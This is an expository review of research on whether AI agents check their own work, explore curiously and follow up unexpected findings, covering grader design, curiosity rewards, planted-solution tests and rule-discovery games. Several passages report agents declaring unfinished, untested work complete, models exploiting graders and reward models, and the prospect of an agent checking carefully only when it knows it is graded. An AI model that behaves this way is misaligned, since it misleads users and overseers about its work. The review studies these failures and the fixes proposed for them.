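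*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that language models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and *Are You Sure?* (2023) notes that trying to do so could lower their performance. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes other work in which models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. Models did better when they could check their answers against something external, such as the result of running their code.

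DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that this was not a fixed limit of language models. It could flag a doubtful step in an AIME question and go back to it without outside feedback. It had received that feedback during training, when a program graded a very large number of its answers. Its higher accuracy may also reflect better first attempts, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from correcting mistakes.

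This kind of training works best where a program can check the answer. Models have remained poor critics of their own work when quality is a matter of judgment. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of research at Anthropic in 2026, reports that agents were overconfident when evaluating their own output and overlooked mediocre results, especially in visual design.

### Agents that finish too early

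An agent on a long job usually decides for itself when the work is done. Anthropic's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* reports that agents declared half-built projects finished and often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish. Cheesecake Labs' *Harness Engineering* gives the example of an agent that sent one request to a server, received the standard success code and called the integration finished. That code shows that the server handled the request, but the agent could have received it even if the feature was broken.

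Anthropic's first remedy was to write down at the start what "finished" would mean. According to AI Engineer, an initial agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into files that outlast the session, including a list of features. An agent in a later session can then compare the project with that list instead of judging from a quick look at the code.

Anthropic used a different fix for Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up as the context window filled. It added context resets, in which a fresh session takes over with a written handover. BestHub's *From Code Writing to Continuous Development* reports that the later Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer needed the resets and could continue from an automatic summary of their earlier work. This suggests that the early stopping was a weakness of a particular model and does not necessarily reflect a lasting indifference to whether the work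 was right.

Rajasekaran (2026), also at Anthropic, took the decision away from the agent that did the work. One agent plans the project, a second builds it in stages, and a third evaluates each stage. The builder and evaluator work to a written contract that sets out what the stage must achieve. The evaluator opens the running application and clicks its buttons, as a user would. If a stage fails, the builder tries again, and a stage can go through 5 to 15 rounds. In about four hours, and for $124, the system built a complete program for recording and editing music.

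The design shows that developers can get persistent checking from a system whose builder has no inclination to check, though one successful build can't show how much the evaluator contributed. The persistence comes from the scaffold, so the system checks only what the contract and the evaluator's standards cover. InfoQ (2026) notes that people are still important for calibrating the evaluator at the start.

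### Satisfying the grader or finding out what is true

In all of these cases, the agent has a reason to check its work until the grader is likely to accept it, which may be before the work is right. Suppose that out of 100 first attempts by the code agent, 80 are right, 12 are wrong in ways that the grader's tests detect, and 8 are wrong in ways that they miss, such as crashing on an empty list. The grader accepts the 80 and the 8, so the agent starts with a score of 88 and can raise it to 100 by finding and fixing the 12. It gains nothing by finding the other 8, because they already get full marks. If extra work reduces its reward even slightly, training will teach it not to look for them.

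In competition mathematics, an answer the grader accepts is almost always right. But the grader used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero checked only the final answer, so a lucky result from faulty reasoning received the same reward as a sound proof. The gap between accepted and correct answers is larger when the grader is itself a trained model. DeepSeek avoided such graders for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them. It did use them for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer exposure could lead to the same problem.

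Current models may still have this fault. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but we would expect such behaviour from training with imperfect graders.

Developers could narrow the gap by hiding the tests and varying them from task to task. An agent that can't predict which faults a grader will look for does best by looking for any fault that matters, and after enough training it might do so out of habit. Its checking could then go well beyond what a particular grader requires, even though all its reward came from graders. But if the agent learned to recognise when it was being graded, it might check thoroughly in training and submit the first plausible answer once deployed.

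## Can an agent be curious if its weights do not change?

A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that such agents only sample from what they already know, and that curiosity requires more. Some part of the system must get better at predicting how its surroundings respond, and the agent must choose what to try based on what it expects to learn. The part that improves could be a written list of hypotheses rather than the weights.

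In one example, two agents study a new material. The first thinks up various hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context, without knowing which experiment would be most informative. The second keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the available experiments, and runs the most informative one. It then revises its hypotheses and uses them to choose the next experiment.

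Choosing experiments this way can save many experiments. Suppose there are 64 equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. An agent that checks them one at a time needs about 32 experiments on average. If the agent can always find an experiment for which half the remaining hypotheses predict one result and the other half predict another, it needs only 6.

### The requirements and how to test them

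Amayuelas and colleagues set out five requirements. For four of them, they suggest tests that an experimenter could run without looking inside the system.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the environment responds | The agent predicts the result of an action beforehand, and the experimenter compares the prediction with what happens |
| Update from interaction | After a set of observations, the agent's errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that did not receive them |
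| Act to learn | Among actions about equally useful for the task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when the experimenter removes its intrinsic signal |
| Retain the improvement | Predictions stay accurate after a reset that clears the context but keeps the agent's stored records, and get worse if the reset erases those too |
| Choose what to investigate | None suggested |

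A code agent could meet the first four by predicting what a program will do with unusual inputs, testing the input it expects to learn most from, improving its predictions for other inputs, and keeping that knowledge for a later session. Amayuelas and colleagues would call this agent curious even if a person had told it which program to study. Only open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to come up with the question.

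Giving an agent a choice between two actions that are equally useful for its task, but not equally informative, could help show why it explores. An agent that seeks information only to complete its task has no reason to prefer the more informative action, because each action's usefulness already includes the value of its information for the task. A consistent preference would therefore suggest that the agent has a curiosity drive or values information for its own sake. Testing for a drive by removing the intrinsic signal may be impossible, because an agent that learned to explore from ordinary reward may have no separate signal to remove.

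The tests are meant for systems whose design does not reveal how they work, such as large neural networks. Until someone tests such a system, Amayuelas and colleagues would conclude only that nobody has shown that it is curious. This is more cautious than their main claim that current agents do not explore curiously. They can support that claim for systems whose published designs lack a necessary part, but a neural network might have acquired that part in training.

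### How existing systems measure up

Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, saves programs for the skills it has learned and retrieves them for similar tasks. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this memory changes what Voyager does, but point out that no part of Voyager scores predictions about how the game will respond, so it can't direct its actions to where its predictions are poor. They criticize the AI Scientist, a system that generates and tests research hypotheses, because it works on problems within a frame that people have set and so doesn't fully choose what to investigate.

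*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "curiosity" more loosely. Its phone-operating agent predicts what the next screen will show and compares this with what appears. When the mismatches in an app add up to a set threshold, the agent looks up documentation, source code and records of past use, and condenses them into notes. The notes raised its success rate by six percentage points on average. Although the agent predicts its environment, it responds to ignorance mostly by reading existing material rather than by experimenting with the app.

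For Amayuelas and colleagues, an example that does meet the first four requirements is WorldLLM, by Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025). In this system, one language model predicts the result of each action with the help of a list of hypotheses in its prompt. Another language model reads recent observations and proposes changes to the list. The system scores a list *H* by how probable it makes those observations:

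score(H) = Σ log p(s′ | s, a, H)

A new list replaces the current one if it scores higher, and sometimes even if it scores lower, which helps the search get unstuck. Meanwhile, an explorer chooses actions and earns intrinsic reward based on the predictions.

Levy and colleagues tested WorldLLM in a text game where water makes seeds grow and grown plants feed baby herbivores. The table shows how often the correct result was among the model's three most likely predictions. The two middle columns use hypotheses from WorldLLM and differ in how the explorer was rewarded. For the last column, the researchers trained the predicting model's weights on observations from the explorer rewarded for prediction error.

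| | No hypotheses | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up one object | 100% | 67% | 20% | 100% |
| Picking up two objects | 0% | 34% | 0% | 100% |
| Growing a plant | 0% | 74% | 3% | 100% |
| Growing a small herbivore | 0% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Growing a large herbivore | 0% | 29% | 0% | 100% |

The model learned a good deal about plants from the hypotheses but became worse at predicting what happens when the agent picks up one object. Rewarding prediction error worked partly because the game describes its more complex events in longer sentences, which are harder to predict. This led the explorer to the events that mattered, but it might not do so in other environments.

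Levy and colleagues expected written hypotheses to carry over better than trained weights when the game changed, but both methods did poorly when its descriptions were rewritten in a different form. The model with hypotheses never predicted growth correctly, while the model with trained weights was correct 7% of the time for plants, 21% for small herbivores and 67% for large ones. The hypotheses often contained specific examples in the old wording instead of general rules. The model was small (Phi-3-mini), and Levy and colleagues suggest that a more capable one might write better hypotheses.

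WorldLLM is also only a partial example of curiosity with fixed weights. Its two language models do not change, but the system keeps training its explorer, a small separate network, as it plays.

AutoDiscovery, by Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), comes closer to choosing its own questions. It receives a dataset but no research question, then proposes hypotheses and writes programs to test them. To measure belief in a hypothesis, it prompts a language model several times to judge whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing the model the result. Suppose the model answers yes 8 times out of 10 beforehand and once out of 10 afterwards. AutoDiscovery's formula pools the answers and gives an average belief of 75% before the experiment and 45% after it. Because the average has crossed 50%, AutoDiscovery counts the result as a surprise and searches more among related hypotheses.

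AutoDiscovery tested 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets and found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. Evaluators with postgraduate degrees in technical subjects agreed that 67% of its surprising results were surprising. This figure was only 11% when the search rewarded results that the model labeled as surprising, instead of results that changed the model's measured beliefs.

The original system had a flaw relevant to the requirement to update from interaction. It asked for the model's initial belief in each hypothesis without showing the model what earlier experiments had found, so it could count nearly the same discovery as a surprise many times. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed some of these surprises and judged that earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44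 in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

When the researchers gave the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief, the number of surprises fell from about 85 to 53 in runs of 200 experiments. They then rewarded the search only for surprises that remained after the model had seen those findings, but it found no more of them than before. When they also made the search skip hypotheses to which earlier findings were relevant and favour those unlike anything it had tested, it found 31% more of these remaining surprises on average. To investigate well, the system therefore needed both to make better predictions and to use them when choosing what to test.

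### Is learning from context enough?

A language model's predictions can improve during a task even though its weights do not change. If a code agent sees a program crash on two kinds of empty input, it may correctly predict a crash on a third. Some researchers describe this in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. On this account, the model learns many possible patterns in pretraining, then treats those that fit what it has just read as more likely. If so, a language model's predictions might already improve in the way curiosity requires.

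Amayuelas and colleagues grant that in-context learning can, with some limitations, meet the requirements to predict the environment and update from interaction. This weakens the argument that an agent with fixed weights cannot be curious, because the ideal Bayesian agent of Good's theorem also follows a fixed rule for turning its observations into predictions. An agent that always applies the same rule can still learn if its record of observations grows.

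One answer is that in-context learning alone does not make an agent act in order to learn, or keep what it learned after the observations leave its context. An agent may run a test because that test usually helps with similar tasks, without estimating what it would learn. It may also fail to use what it finds, as Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*.

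Both gaps seem fixable without changing weights during use. A file of notes can preserve what an agent has learned, and training can teach the agent to choose informative actions. The LaMer agent, for example, gave up some success on its first attempt at Minesweeper but did much better within three attempts. *Look Before You Leap* describes a more direct method, which alternates between practice at completing tasks and practice at exploring, with a separate reward for each. Agents trained this way did substantially better on later tasks. Both experiments show that a developer can train habits of exploration before deployment, though neither shows that an agent would choose the more informative of two equally useful actions.

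Amayuelas and colleagues object that ordinary reinforcement learning updates the weights between tasks, which is too late to help an agent respond to what it has just seen. They acknowledge that training across many environments complicates this objection, because the trained agent can adapt within a new one.

### Can an in-context learner supply the reward?

Elmoznino and colleagues examined whether predictions from an in-context learner can be used to train a curious agent. In their set-up, the agent enters an environment whose rules, θ, it does not know. What it observes next depends on the current state *s*, its action *a* and those rules. A predictor has already practised on many such environments, and its weights are now fixed. It predicts the next observation from the history *h* of the run so far:

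ρ(s′ | h) = Σ_θ p(s′ | s, a, θ) · p(θ | h)

The predictor averages the predictions of every possible set of rules, giving more weight to rules that fit the history. A separate network, the policy, chooses the actions. Training rewards the policy for finding informative observations in many environments, so that it learns how to explore a new one.

The ideal reward is information gain:

I(s′; θ | h) = H(s′ | h) − H(s′ | h, θ)

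H is average surprise. The first term is the predictor's expected surprise at the next observation, and the second is the noise, the surprise that would remain even if the predictor were given the rules. The designer would have to subtract the noise to turn a reward for surprise into one for information gain. But the predictor outputs only its average prediction over all the possible rules, not what it would predict given the true ones.

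A designer might try to estimate the noise indirectly, for example by hiding one observation from the predictor and checking how its other predictions change. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no such method is exact in every environment. For any reward calculated from a finite number of the predictor's probabilities, the average reward differs from the information gain in at least one environment.

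The proof uses an environment with two states, which we can picture as a light that is on or off. At each step, the light switches with a fixed probability θ that the agent does not know. We can compare two versions of this environment that differ only in which values of θ are likely.

| | Possible values of θ | Information gain from the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10% or 30%, equally likely | 0.047 bits |
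| Version B | 5%, 20% or 35%, with probabilities 2/9, 5/9 and 2/9 | 0.050 bits |

Every sequence of up to four observations has the same probability in both versions, so a reward based on the predictor's probabilities for these sequences has the same average in both. The information gain differs between the versions, so the average reward cannot equal it in both. A reward that used longer sequences could distinguish this pair, but it would fail on another pair.

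Such pairs always exist because the probability of a sequence of *Q* observations depends only on the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ to the power *Q* − 1. The amount of noise depends on the average of a more complicated function of θ, an average that no finite number of the others can determine.

The error in this example is only 0.003 bits. The theorem rules out a reward that is exactly right in every environment, but an approximate reward could still make an agent explore well. The theorem also covers only rewards calculated from a single predictor's probabilities. *CIG* (2026) estimates information gain from disagreement among several predictors, so the designer can compare separate hypotheses instead of having only their average.

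### When the result depends only on the action

Elmoznino and colleagues found two workable rewards for environments where the result of an action depends on the hidden rules but not on the current state. Tossing a coin is an example because one toss does not affect the next, whereas a step north in a maze leads to a different place from each square.

One of these rewards is learning progress, which compares how well the predictor explains an observation before and after learning from it. If the result does not depend on the state, the designer can ask the predictor how likely the same result would be if the agent repeated the action:

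rⁱ = log ρ(same result | h, the result, same action again) − log ρ(the result | h)

In a maze, this calculation would require the predictor to return to the earlier square while keeping what it has learned since. An in-context learner generally can't do that, because it predicts only the next step from the latest position in its record.

The other reward measures how much an observation helps with later predictions. The designer hides the observation, checks how much worse the predictor does on everything that follows, and adds up the differences:

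rⁱ = Σ [ log ρ(later observation | full history) − log ρ(later observation | history without s′) ]

For the coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, this reward for the first toss averages 0.32 bits if there are two tosses in total and 0.41 bits if there are three. It approaches the true information gain of 0.53 bits as the number of tosses grows. It is too low in short runs because a few later tosses cannot show everything the first toss revealed about the coin. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that when results depend only on actions, on average, information gain lies between this reward and learning progress.

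In a maze, the second reward has another error that does not disappear in longer runs. An agent that already knows the whole maze can still predict its next square better after seeing which square it is on, so it would earn reward for an observation that taught it nothing about the maze's layout. The designer could reduce this error by checking only predictions about the distant future, but removing it completely would require an infinite delay followed by an infinite run.

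Both rewards were tested in three tasks where results depend only on actions. In the surface-measuring task, noisy and almost noiseless areas alternated in a chessboard pattern. Policies trained on either reward did as well as one trained directly on the task, but the policy trained on surprise did worse than random measurement. In Mastermind, with 279,936 possible codes and eight guesses, both rewards still worked well when some of the feedback was unreliable.

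The third task, Alchemy, gave the agent five experiments to find out how potions change stones. In a noisy version, one kind of stone always turned into a random stone. The reward for better later predictions produced the best results in this version, while the reward for surprise again did worse than acting at random.

These policies explored new environments without changing their weights, which counts against the simple claim that an agent with fixed weights can't act to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues accept the work as a step in this direction, but point out that it does not address how the agent would retain what it learns. The tasks are also much simpler than most work that agents do. Elmoznino and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each task, and note that large language models often assign probabilities that differ from those of an ideal Bayesian. They also trained the predictors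 on random actions, so a predictor may become less accurate when a curious policy reaches unfamiliar situations.

A code agent's work only partly meets the condition for a reliable reward, because a test's result depends on what the agent has already changed in the program. The agent could make its tests more like separate coin tosses by restoring the same saved copy of the program before each experiment. It couldn't do this with a live website, where other people's actions also affect the result.

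### Keeping what the agent has learned

In-context learning has practical limits even when an agent explores well. The context window eventually fills up, and Elmoznino and colleagues note that predictions improve less and less as the context grows. For the agent to retain what it learns for longer, it can store it in a memory outside the model, or the developer can update the model's weights.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that memory can support continual learning while the base model stays the same. It proposes checking whether the agent still has a piece of information, can find it, uses it, and does better as a result. An experimenter would also compare the agent with a copy whose memory is reset. This comparison is similar to the retention test of Amayuelas and colleagues, but it measures task success instead of prediction accuracy.

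What the agent stores also matters. *BayesEvolve* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that searched for the best solution to mathematical test problems with a fixed number of trials. Some relied on archives of good solutions or summaries of recent trials. The BayesEvolve agent instead estimated how good untried solutions were likely to be, kept track of how uncertain those estimates were, and made better use of its trials. An agent can use such estimates to decide where to look next, beyond repeating what has already worked.

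Amayuelas and colleagues doubt that memory will be enough in the long run, because it can influence the model only through a limited context. Putting knowledge in the weights avoids this limit. *SENSEI* (2025), for example, trains a model of the agent's environment while the agent explores, so what the agent learns remains in the weights. It first uses a vision-language model to identify which images of the environment look interesting. The agent then seeks out such situations and, from there, explores where its predictions are most uncertain.

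Updating a language model's weights can make it forget what it learned before. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a small model 20 invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. When they trained the model on one statement of each fact, in two formats, by the end it could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, it could answer 46%.

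The difference in retention came from the training material for later facts. In another experiment, using varied examples for ten later facts raised accuracy on an earlier one by about 38 percentage points, while using them for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. Forgetting was not always complete. In 54 cases where the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it still typically assigned the original statement a much higher probability than it had before learning it.

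The original model gave an acceptable answer to 91% of questions when the relevant fact was in its prompt. The graders were more lenient in that test, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 46%. An agent with a memory would also have to find the right fact for each question instead of being given it.

Practising old material can greatly reduce forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model retained 19.3% of its first task after five later updates, but 84.8% when each update also included material from earlier tasks. Even with this practice, the model recalled only 31% of all the facts it had been taught, compared with 61.2% for a model that learned all 3,000 at once. The method also requires keeping the old material, so an agent that learned this way would still need a memory outside its weights.

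## Do current agents follow up surprises and choose informative tests?

An agent can learn from an unexpected observation only if it notices that the observation matters. Engländer and colleagues define environmental curiosity as the capability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. An agent could have this capability because of a curiosity drive, or because it expects the information to help with its task.

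To measure it, they left complete solutions where agents would come across them in three sets of tasks: varied command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench), software repairs (SWE-bench), and everyday errands done through simulated apps (AppWorld). In the first two, the solution was a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, described on the help page as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

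The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning they had trained on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. Each agent attempted every task ten times. The table shows how often a solution appeared in the agent's input and how often the agent investigated it, for example by opening or running the file.

| | Terminal-Bench: saw it | Looked into it | SWE-bench: saw it | Looked into it | AppWorld: saw it | Looked into it |
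|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 98.2% | 17.4% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 53.4% | 5.9% | 100% | 0.3% |
| Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 93.9% | 14.8% | 90.8% | 6.3% |

Planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but by only 1 percentage point on SWE-bench and 2.6 on AppWorld. In one AppWorld run, the model listed "solution" among the available apps and then went straight to the help page for the phone app.

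Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This is true on SWE-bench and AppWorld, but on Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 and Command A looked into about 63% of the solutions they saw. All three models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do better.

### Curiosity or cheating?

A low rate of agents using the planted answer in "solution.sh" could be a sign of honesty, because the file might be an answer key they are not supposed to use. The instructions told the agent to complete the task "all by yourself", although the rest of that sentence was about not asking the user for help.

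However, Engländer and colleagues counted an agent as curious if it opened the file, even if it then told the user what it had found. The Terminal-Bench instructions also required the agent to investigate every file it discovered, so when gpt-oss-120b passed over the solution there, it disobeyed an instruction as well as missing an opportunity.

In runs where agents saw a solution and did not look into it, the researchers also had GLM-4.7 classify the agents' written reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. Across two models and three sets of tasks, it found that agents said they preferred their own approach in 0.2% to 4.9% of these runs. It found no run in which the agent suspected a trap.

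Among the other runs, the agent never mentioned the solution in more than 96% of those on SWE-bench and 50% of those with gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench. In another 44.6% of the gpt-oss-120b runs, the agent mentioned the solution but made no plan to investigate. According to the paper's discussion, the agents' reasoning does not mention the solutions, but in this last group it did. Some of those agents may have avoided the file for reasons they did not write down.

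Changing the file's name provides better evidence against deliberate avoidance. When the solution was in a file called "README.md", which programmers routinely open and which wouldn't seem like cheating to read, gpt-oss-120b looked into it in 37.5% of runs, almost the same rate as before. On SWE-bench, a filename with an instruction to read the file first also made no difference.

The agents could also use the solutions. When told to find and run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks. When it was instead asked, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had seen might be relevant, it looked into the solution in 53.3% of runs. These results suggest that the agents mostly failed to recognise that the file was relevant.

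Such a failure is a disadvantage even for an agent that cares only about its task. Suppose gpt-oss-120b had thought there was only a 10% chance that the file was genuine. Running a genuine solution would have raised its success rate from about 45% to about 82%, so opening the file would have added nearly 4 percentage points to its chance of success. Opening it would have taken one command, and successful runs typically took about 26 turns.

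### Tools, reasoning and instructions

More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more likely to look into the solution on Terminal-Bench. It did so in 11.1% of runs at the low reasoning setting, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. The share of seen solutions that it looked into also rose, from 18% to 46%, so the increase was not just because it saw the file more often. On AppWorld, the rate stayed close to zero at every setting.

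Instructions helped too. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b looked into the solution in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore first raised this to 29.3%, and adding "Be curious" raised it only to 30.1%. Telling it to investigate every file had the largest effect, raising the rate to 37.1%. This instruction also gave the highest success rate on the original tasks, 44.5% compared with 40% for the basic prompt.

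Giving the agent more tools had the opposite effect. Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had only a command line with agents that also had a dedicated file-editing tool. They tested two models on SWE-bench, each in the Terminus and SWE-agent scaffolds. The version of Command A in this test had been trained on software repairs.

| | Looked: command line only | Looked: with editor | Solved: command line only | Solved: with editor |
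|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 48.6% |
| Command A, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 35.2% |

The researchers say that removing the editor roughly doubles how often agents look, which is true in SWE-agent but not in Terminus. They suggest that an agent with an editor goes straight to changing code, while one without it has to examine its surroundings first. They also say that the settings that most encourage curiosity give the best performance. This was true of the instructions they tried, but the editor made agents less curious and more successful, so a developer choosing tools by success rate alone would have kept it.

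### Can training make agents notice more?

The researchers also tested whether training on a narrow range of tasks makes agents less curious. They trained one copy of Command A on AppWorld's own tasks and another on the wider variety of tasks in Terminal-Bench. Both copies learned from gpt-oss-120b's shortest successful run on each task.

They measured how often an agent would look into a solution at least once in *k* attempts:

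interaction@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here *n* is the number of attempts the agent made at a task, *c* is the number in which it looked into the solution, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent looked once in ten attempts, the measure would be 10% for *k* = 1 and 100% for *k* = 10.

On AppWorld, the narrowly trained agent looked into the solution in 3.7% of single attempts, and the broadly trained one in 6.3%. Within ten attempts, the rates were 26.9% and 41.5%. (The paper's text gives 29.8% for the narrowly trained agent, but its tables give 26.9%, which is also the average of the three training runs.) On the original AppWorld tasks, the narrowly trained agent solved more on a single attempt (43.8% vs. 34.7%) but slightly fewer within ten attempts (62.0% vs. 64.3%), which suggests that its attempts were less varied.

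On Terminal-Bench, the agent trained on AppWorld looked into fewer solutions, but mainly because it saw fewer. Both agents looked into just over 60% of the solutions they saw. Narrow training therefore seems to have reduced attention to surprises mainly on familiar tasks, where the agent had already learned which commands it needed. Training on similar tasks does not always have this effect. On SWE-bench, the version trained on software repairs looked into solutions more often than the Terminal-Bench version (21.5% compared with 14.8%).

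Engländer and colleagues then tried to train agents to notice more, in three ways:

- They selected training examples in which the agent's first moves were curious.
- They removed files partway through a task and put them back later, so that the agent would have to cope with a changing environment.
- They inserted bad moves into the examples, without training the agent to imitate them, so that it would learn to recover.

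None of these attempts made agents look into solutions more often. The researchers describe them only briefly, so it is hard to judge how thorough the attempts were. The researchers suggest that the usual training examples are part of the problem. An expert's commands nearly always return what the expert was looking for, so a model that imitates the expert learns to look for particular information and act on it. It gets no practice at changing its plan when it finds something unexpected. Choosing the shortest successful run probably makes this worse, because it removes detours.

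All three attempts relied on imitation. In the LaMer experiments, by contrast, the agent earned more reward when it used what it had found on an earlier attempt. Rewarding agents for following up unexpected findings might work better than showing them examples.

### Choosing experiments for a given goal

The best current models can be very good at choosing tests when someone has set the goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret but published a similar one as an illustration. In it, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a nine-language pool of about 5 billion, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts new text as well as possible.

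The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported back. This kept programming skill from affecting the comparison. Twenty-four human experts used the same coding agent, with at least two experts on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip used to train AI models.

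Jaffe and Sherburn measured efficiency as:

compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed to reach a score) / (computing time the model needed to reach the same score)

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the researchers compared how long each took to reach the weaker one's final score. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the multiplier was 2.

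Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The model's advantage in final results was smaller. It improved on a simple starting solution 1.14 times as much as the experts did. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, had a multiplier of only 0.12, and GLM-5.3, a later version of one of the models that ignored planted solutions, had a multiplier of 0.59.

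An agent can have this skill and still ignore the unexpected, because noticing a surprise requires something TasteVal doesn't test. In TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem and defined success. Every result bears on a question the model was already asking, and usually comes with a score that shows whether its last idea helped. A planted solution appears in output that the agent requested for another purpose, so the agent has to realise without prompting that the solution is relevant. An agent can estimate the value of a test only for possibilities it has considered, so if it never considers that its folder might contain the answer, it may choose excellent tests and still not open the file.

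TasteVal's rules also required each researcher to use the whole computing budget, which may explain why a model kept working after its first good result.

Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems to see how much the models relied on having a score. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The human experts it was compared with had also been able to see their scores. In almost every run, the models responded to the missing score by building their own tests of progress.

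The models were less careful than the best humans about checking whether a result was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Humans also asked more questions about work in progress. In all 24 human attempts, the expert questioned an assistant that could see what the coding agent was doing, typically 28 times. Models questioned the assistant in 69% of their attempts, typically 4 times when they did.

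More thinking between experiments may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for results, it often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand and decided what result would make it abandon an experiment. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement. Predicting a result and comparing it with what happens makes surprises easier to recognise, and is part of what Amayuelas and colleagues require of a curious agent.

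### Looking for evidence against a hypothesis

The study with planted solutions didn't include Opus 5.5, so the two studies together can't show that one model is both good at choosing tests and bad at noticing surprises. Results for gpt-oss-120b come closer to showing this, in an experiment based on a game that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples. The rule is any three numbers in increasing order, but many people first guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two.

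A player with that guess might test 8, 10, 12. Both rules allow this triple, so the answer will be yes either way and the player won't learn which rule is right. Testing 1, 5, 6 is better because the true rule allows it but the narrow rule doesn't. If the player thinks the two rules are equally likely, this test provides 1 bit of information.

A test is useful if its result depends on which hypothesis is true. Testing examples that don't fit your hypothesis is not always the best strategy, because if the true rule is narrower than your hypothesis, only an example that fits the hypothesis can expose the mistake.

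In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced the numbers with words. A model might see three vertebrates and guess that the hidden rule is "vertebrates" when it is actually "animals". To find out that the rule is broader, it has to test things that aren't vertebrates. They tested 12 models on 100 such games. Models that more often tested examples outside their current hypothesis found the rule more often. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of the games.

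Although gpt-oss-120b passed over most planted solutions, it was among the best players of the games. It solved 68% of them, and 53% of its tests ruled out its current hypothesis. It could therefore look for evidence against its own ideas when the game called for it, but it often failed to follow up surprises that nothing pointed out to it.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) found a stronger tendency to seek confirmation. It tested 11 models using number triples, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its current guess than triples that broke it. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that tried more triples that broke their guess tended to do better.

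They then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. One told the model to pick a property of its last triple and make a new triple with the opposite property. The other told it to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't. In the six versions with extended reasoning, these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Without extended reasoning, the first prompt helped somewhat, but the second lowered the average.

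Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models to behave this way without the prompts. The trained models did better on a different rule-discovery task and were better at correcting wrong answers in mathematics. Training can therefore teach models a general habit of testing their own guesses, although the attempts to train agents to notice planted solutions failed.

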